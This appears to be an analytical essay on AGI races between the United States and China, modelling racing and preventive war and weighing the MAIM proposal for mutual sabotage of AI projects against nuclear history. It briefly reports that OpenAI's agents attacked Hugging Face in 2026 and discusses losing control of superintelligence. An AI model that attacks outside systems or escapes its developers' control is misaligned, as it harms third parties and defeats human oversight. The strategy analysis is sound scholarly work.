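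Suppose AGI would be worth 50. A state that deploys it first can expect a payoff of −65 (0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10). If its rival deploys first, it can expect −100. So it deploys, even though both states would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of AGI values in which this happens the "suicide region", which runs from 11 to 122 in this example.

The table sets I at 10 and p at 0.9 and shows how the threshold depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits.

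| If the state waits | Threshold when D = 1,000 | Threshold when D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear case: peace continues | 122 | 1,122 |
| AI case: rival deploys and takes everything | 11 | 11 |
| AI case: rival deploys, waiting state gets 25% | 22 | 22 |
| AI case: rival deploys, waiting state gets 45% | 111 | 111 |
| AI case: rival also waits | 122 | 1,122 |

The last row is the same as the first. If a state could count on its rival to wait, the risk of disaster would deter it from deploying AGI just as retaliation deters it from a nuclear strike. The two cases therefore differ because Tan assumes that waiting brings peace in the nuclear case, but in the AI case leaves the rival with AGI and the waiting state with almost no share of the benefits.

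Giving the state that waits a small share of the value would not remove the suicide region. When D is 1,000, that share would have to be about 48 per cent. So the more important assumption is that the rival will go ahead whatever happens.

Tan also assumes that the loser has no second-strike capability against an AGI-armed winner. That is the point in dispute, and there is good reason to doubt it, because submarines are hard to find and decoys are hard to see through. The assumption matters even more than his formula reflects, because he values second place at zero if the AGI works, the same as if nobody had built it, whereas a conquered country would lose a great deal. If conquest meant a loss of 100, the threshold would fall from 11 to below zero, and a state would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it just to keep its rival from winning. A secure nuclear force makes conquest much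 less likely, which removes most of that pressure.

Tan adds that each side may think its own AGI would be safer. In that case, the worse the possible disaster, the more a state hurries. With D at 1,000, a state that thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control and its rival has an 89 per cent chance would also deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it.

### Does racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that if these assumptions are true, a race is far too dangerous.

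A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the American project. The United States might also lose control of its own system, which would be especially dangerous if the system could defeat every other country's armed forces. To stay ahead of all its rivals, the system would have to improve so fast that engineers would have little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China, and could use it to stage a coup against the democracy the race was meant to protect.

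This argument is strong against anyone who expects the winner to gain total superiority. It is weaker against someone who expects a large but limited advantage, because the rival would then have less reason to attack and the system would be less dangerous if it escaped control. However, a limited advantage also gives countries less reason to race.

The two sides also disagree about what kind of game the race is. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for each state whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is instead a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. The table gives illustrative payoffs from Katzke and Futerman and from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

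| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing, as described by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, after their objections | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

On Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. On the numbers in the middle row, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for restraint depends on the further benefits they expect from cooperation, such as shared safety research. If those benefits raised the payoff from mutual restraint to 4, a state should hold back whenever its rival was more likely than not to do the same. The numbers are invented, but they show that the case for restraint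 depends on how much better mutual restraint is than racing and on how much each side trusts the other to hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a race would make AI more dangerous. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Many safety tests are useful only if a developer can stop when a system fails, and competition makes stopping harder. Some risks, such as the misuse of a system that works perfectly, call for laws and treaties as well as technical progress.

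### The best case for racing

One of the best arguments for racing is an example from Katzke and Futerman themselves. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the United States. If the American government considers these outcomes equally bad, it should go ahead, even if it is not reckless and does not want to rule the world.

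An agreement could change this answer if inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to less than 10 per cent. American nuclear weapons could also change it. If China kept control of its system, and those weapons made a Chinese victory less than half as bad as losing control, the United States would do better to hold back.

Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and that earlier AGI would bring earlier cures for diseases. These are reasons to build AGI soon, but only the fear of a rival is a reason to build it first.

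Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think no government can be that certain, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. They also argued that the United States and China were not yet in a race to AGI, citing a 2025 study that found no sign of one in China's public statements or investments. Their argument is a fair reply to people who call the race inevitable, but it is less helpful to a government that expects its rival to work in secret.

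### How did companies and governments behave in 2026?

AI companies' conduct in 2026 suggests that they wanted to slow down but were afraid to do so alone. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that promise and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

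In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to adopting only the first of these measures without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment. Katzke and Futerman note that in 2024 Amodei had called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

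After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported a broader pause in September. Tan predicts that warning shots like the July attack will not slow a race by themselves, because the damage from a disaster falls on everyone. The pauses count slightly against this prediction, but they were a response to accidents that could also bring OpenAI lawsuits and new rules. Those would fall mainly on the company responsible, so they are a reason to wait even in Tan's model.

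The American government refused to slow down. In late September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi, the United States had announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries planned another exchange by November.

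Trump's refusal fits the belief that second place would be intolerable, but a president who only wanted economic growth might also have refused. The dialogue shows that both governments see some shared danger. An incident channel could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

### Which states could live with second place?

A state with a secure nuclear force, whether the United States or one of its rivals, could probably survive losing an AI race. It might lose markets, influence and a few disputed islands, but the winner could not safely invade it. The United States would have more to lose than China, however, because it has so many allies to protect.

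Better counterforce would threaten a state with a small and vulnerable nuclear force, such as North Korea, long before it threatened China. An attack that destroyed 95 per cent of the warheads would leave China with about 30, but a state that started with 50 would have only two or three. If the attack destroyed 99 per cent, China would still have about six, but the other state would probably have one or none.

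Countries without nuclear weapons would have to rely on an ally or on their own conventional forces, as weaker states did before 1945. Some might build nuclear weapons. Waltz listed fear of an enemy's conventional strength among the main reasons states want them, and thought some would find them cheaper and safer than a ruinous conventional arms race. A country that could not match its neighbour's AI might make the same choice, though its neighbour could attack before the weapons were ready.

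## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI lead?

A state that expects to lose an AI race and cannot accept the result could attack the leader's project before it is finished. Such a preventive attack would aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. States have attacked several nuclear programmes for this reason, but have decided against attacking others.

### Why a promise is not enough

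War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should usually prefer a deal to a fight. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rational states may still fight for two main reasons. They may disagree about who would win because they hide or exaggerate their strength, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, which is called a commitment problem.

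A rising state has a commitment problem because other states cannot trust its promises about how it will behave once it is stronger. Suppose the United States promised never to use superintelligence against China. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states in such a case would prefer a guarantee to a war, but they know the guarantee would be worthless once one of them was dominant. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that if power shifts far and fast enough, the rising state is certain to want to break its promise. The other state expects this and attacks while it still can.

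For example, suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 every year. One is in decline, and it values a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff now. Getting the whole prize every year is therefore worth 10 to it (1/(1 − 0.9)). If it fights now, it has a 0.5 chance of winning the whole prize for good, and the war reduces its payoff by 0.1 a year. Fighting is therefore worth 4.0 ((0.5 − 0.1) × 10).

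If the state waits a year, its chance of winning will fall to 0.05, and it can then expect to lose more than it gains by fighting. The rival will no longer need to offer it anything. The most the state can get by waiting is therefore the whole prize this year and nothing afterwards, which is worth 1.0. That is less than it expects to get by attacking now, so it attacks.

Nuclear weapons change the result by making war more damaging to the attacker. Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of provoking nuclear retaliation, which would raise the attacker's losses from 0.1 to 5.1 a year. The average loss from war rises to 0.6, and fighting is worth −1.0 ((0.5 − 0.6) × 10). The state would be better off waiting even if it expected to end up with nothing. With the other numbers unchanged, a 6 per cent chance of retaliation would make waiting as good as fighting.

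The speed of the shift matters as well.

| Case | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in a year | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Same fall, but war costs 0.6 a year | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| War costs 0.1, and chance of winning falls by 0.05 a year | 4.0 | 4.15 |

In the last case, fighting next year would still be worth 3.5 to the state, so the rival has to keep treating it well. Getting the whole prize this year and 3.5 next year is worth 4.15 (1 + 0.9 × 3.5), so a deal is possible. A slow decline can therefore be peaceful even if it leaves the state as weak as a sudden one would.

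The example treats total defeat as worth zero. If defeat instead meant conquest, with or without a war, and conquest were worth −1 a year, waiting would be worth at most −8 (1 − 0.9 × 10). Fighting, with an average loss of 0.6 a year from the war, would be worth −6 ((0.5 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.6) × 10), so the state would attack even at the risk of nuclear retaliation. With the other numbers unchanged, it would attack whenever conquest was worth less than −0.5 a year. A state whose own nuclear weapons can survive an attack has much less reason to expect conquest.

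### The proposal for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that states could use the threat of such attacks to deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI. They expected a great power to sabotage a rival's project before it could produce an overwhelming advantage. The attacker might secretly corrupt a model's training, break into a data centre's computers, or bomb the building. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War term mutual assured destruction.

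MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. The United States lets Russia own nuclear weapons and threatens to punish it for using them. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival gains the advantage, because afterwards it may be too late. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

A state that relies on MAIM has to find the dangerous project and be able to stop it. Nuclear retaliation requires neither, because a country knows when its cities have been destroyed and can strike back without finding a laboratory. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts Cold War logic because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, while nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by doing so.

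Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as clear attribution of attacks. They conclude that MAIM lacks four and might lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not have to meet nuclear standards, and point out that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. This is a good answer on attribution, but MAIM depends even more than nuclear deterrence on seeing the threat in time.

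### How much AI progress is too much?

A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but AI improves in small steps, so the leading state could avoid giving its rival an obvious moment to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compare this to slicing a salami.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold for an attack that they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without people. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. A model that gets better at ordinary programming will probably also get better at AI research, and its developer can improve it further after training. Anthropic's models were already writing most of the company's code by May 2026, and nobody can say how much more of the research they would have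 to do before an attack was justified.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. States could also explain their limits in private talks, or use minor sabotage as a warning.

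The power grid is a helpful example, but everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, even if they disagreed about how to respond. By contrast, the United States and China might not agree that an intelligence recursion had begun.

### Could a rival see the project?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than supporters of MAIM admit. Satellites can find today's large data centres, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers might one day hide them underground or spread training across many sites.

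Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look much more like ordinary blackmail.

Even good spies would raise many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose one in twenty large training projects is a real bid for dominance, and spies flag 90 per cent of these but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be dangerous (0.045/0.14), so a state that attacked every flagged project would hit harmless ones about twice as often as dangerous ones.

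Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think recursive AI self-improvement would take months or years, long enough for a rival to respond. They are right about the first point, but a government with a policy of attacking suspicious projects is more likely to act on a mistake than one that plans to wait.

### Would sabotage stop it?

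Sabotage seems more likely to delay an AI project than to end it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if someone corrupts the model, they can go back to an earlier copy. MIRI notes that even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also reports that in exercises where players acted as the United States and China, sabotage often slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them.

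In a RAND commentary of March 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also objected that a state that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses much the same as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a project costs 5 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If the state loses only its investment when the project fails, the attempt is unattractive only if sabotage has more than a 95 per cent chance of stopping it.

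Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if the rival carries on. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. They also think today's projects are easy targets because the data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, companies have poor security, and only a few suppliers make the best chips.

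A delay could matter a great deal if the lead was short. If the United States was eight months ahead, sabotage that delayed it by eight months would let China catch up. But American spies could sabotage Chinese projects too. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. If the leader finished its system before it was attacked, it might be able to prevent later attacks.

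### Could sabotage start a war?

A Chinese attack on American data centres would be an attack on the American economy and perhaps on the armed forces, which use some of the same computers. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If so, the threat of sabotage is not believable. In their commentary, Rehman and colleagues feared instead that each side would watch the other so anxiously that they would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

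Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger of escalation comes from the attempt to dominate. They regard that attempt as aggression, and sabotage to stop it as self-defence. To limit the danger, they recommend starting with mild measures and moving gradually to more serious ones, so that a rival has a chance to stop early.

Delaney describes a possible escalation ladder that starts with cyberattacks and covert damage to cables or power connections, then moves to assassinations of researchers and missile strikes. Nuclear weapons are at the top, including explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the country. A gradual approach would give both governments time to negotiate, but it would also give the leading country time to protect its project. If the United States did not know who had cut a cable, it might not recognise the damage as a warning.

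Delaney also estimated about a 25 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) that such threats or attacks would keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States did so. If China expected this, he put the chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 per cent. MAIM could therefore fail even if each step is more likely than not, though these figures are one researcher's judgements.

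### A false belief can be enough

A state could attack to prevent a shift in power that it wrongly expects. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the pace and effects of AI matter more for deterrence than the real pace and effects. A government that wrongly believed AI would make its submarines vulnerable might attack an AI project to save its nuclear deterrent.

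In the bargaining example, a state that expects small losses from war might attack even if it thinks its odds of winning probably won't collapse. Suppose it thinks there is a chance *q* that they will collapse next year and that otherwise they will stay the same. If the rival gave it the whole prize this year, waiting would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.0 × (1 − *q*). With small war losses, fighting is better once *q* is above one in six. If war losses averaged 0.6, the state would not attack at any value of *q*, unless it expected something much worse than getting nothing.

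Governments have fought preventive wars over threats that did not exist. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because they said it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

For that reason, Mueller advises the country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do. He admits that the American government has little control over this, since companies can attract investors by promising enormous effects. But he gives reasons why China might not attack. It might let American companies make the discoveries, then copy them and put them to better use. It might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI system.

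Mazarr thinks Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of decisive defeat approaching. He expects superintelligence to develop through many small steps and to arrive in some fields well before others. If he is right, AI would resemble the slow decline in the example, and a state would not face a single moment when it had to attack or give up. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues, however, that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before superintelligence arrives.

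The state that is ahead might also be the one to attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judged war unlikely overall, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits the bargaining example, because once a state has AGI, its advantage will shrink as its rival catches up. It may also have better weapons to attack with. The United States was in a similar position from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack, though its monopoly on the bomb gave it less power than some people expect from AGI.

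### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

The closest historical parallel to MAIM is a series of plans and attacks aimed at stopping rivals from getting nuclear weapons.

| Target | What other states did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–1954 | American officers suggested preventive war, but presidents refused | First Soviet test in 1949 |
| China, 1963–1964 | The United States considered an attack and sounded out the Soviet Union | First Chinese test in October 1964 |
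| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union hinted at an attack | China kept its weapons |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed a reactor | Iraq started a larger secret programme |
| Iran, around 2010 | A computer worm damaged centrifuges | Delay, followed by expansion |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Early estimates of the delay ranged from months to two years |

American officials were very afraid of a nuclear-armed China. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would cooperate against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb a month later and did not come to dominate Asia. A preventive attack would have started a war to avoid a danger that the United States turned out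 to be able to tolerate.

The 1969 case is the most relevant to two nuclear-armed AI rivals. After fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack, although it was far stronger and China had only a small nuclear arsenal. China's weapons were not necessarily the main reason, since the American response was discouraging and historians disagree about how serious the Soviet threat was.

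Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in an air attack in June 1981 and lost no aircraft. But the attack may have made Saddam Hussein more determined, and Iraq moved its work to secret sites and tried to enrich uranium instead. When the Gulf War began in 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their list of targets, and inspectors later found more than twenty. Iraq had not yet built a bomb when the war and the inspections ended its programme. Israel had more lasting success in Syria, which is not known to have built another reactor since Israel bombed one there in 2007.

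Years of sabotage and the killing of several scientists slowed Iran's nuclear programme but did not stop it. By June 2025, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level needed for a weapon. Israel and the United States then bombed its main enrichment sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Inspectors could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was.

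These attacks suggest that force can delay a rival, but the victim often hides its work afterwards, which makes a second attack harder. A state could hide an advanced AI model more easily than a reactor, since the model is a file that it can copy and store elsewhere. Replacing thousands of destroyed chips would take much longer than copying a file, so bombing might still delay the training of a better model.

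Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so an attacker could bomb them without risking its own cities as China would if it bombed Virginia. The record is therefore stronger evidence that a state would attack a weaker state's AI project than that the United States and China would attack each other's.

### Should data centres be easy to destroy?

The disagreement over MAIM leads to opposite advice about protecting AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against strengthening defences so much that a rival sees it as a serious escalation. If data centres stay vulnerable, a rival can wait, because it can still attack later. Delaney notes that governments favouring this approach could put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

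Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to spread out, hide and defend their computers in case either country breaks its promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour AI systems that can survive an attack. They compare this approach to the Cold War measures that made nuclear rivalry more stable.

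However, a protected submarine lets its owner retaliate without helping it to disarm an enemy, while a protected data centre might produce the technology to disarm one. Mazarr's approach is therefore safest if nuclear weapons remain secure, because a rival can then tolerate an American project that it cannot stop. If those weapons become vulnerable, strong defences around the project could frighten the rival as much as the AI itself.

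In his chapter, Mueller recommends measures that avoid most of this conflict. Better ways to trace cyberattacks would discourage secret sabotage without threatening anyone. Extra power lines and spare equipment would help a country recover but would do little to help it attack another. The leader could also make waiting more attractive to its rival by sharing some of the benefits of AI and withholding them only when the rival misbehaved.

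If China believed that American data centres would be safe from attack in two years, and that American AI would then threaten its survival, it would still have a reason to attack sooner. The United States could reduce this danger by protecting its data centres before its AI looked threatening, but that early it might have little evidence to persuade companies to pay for the protection.
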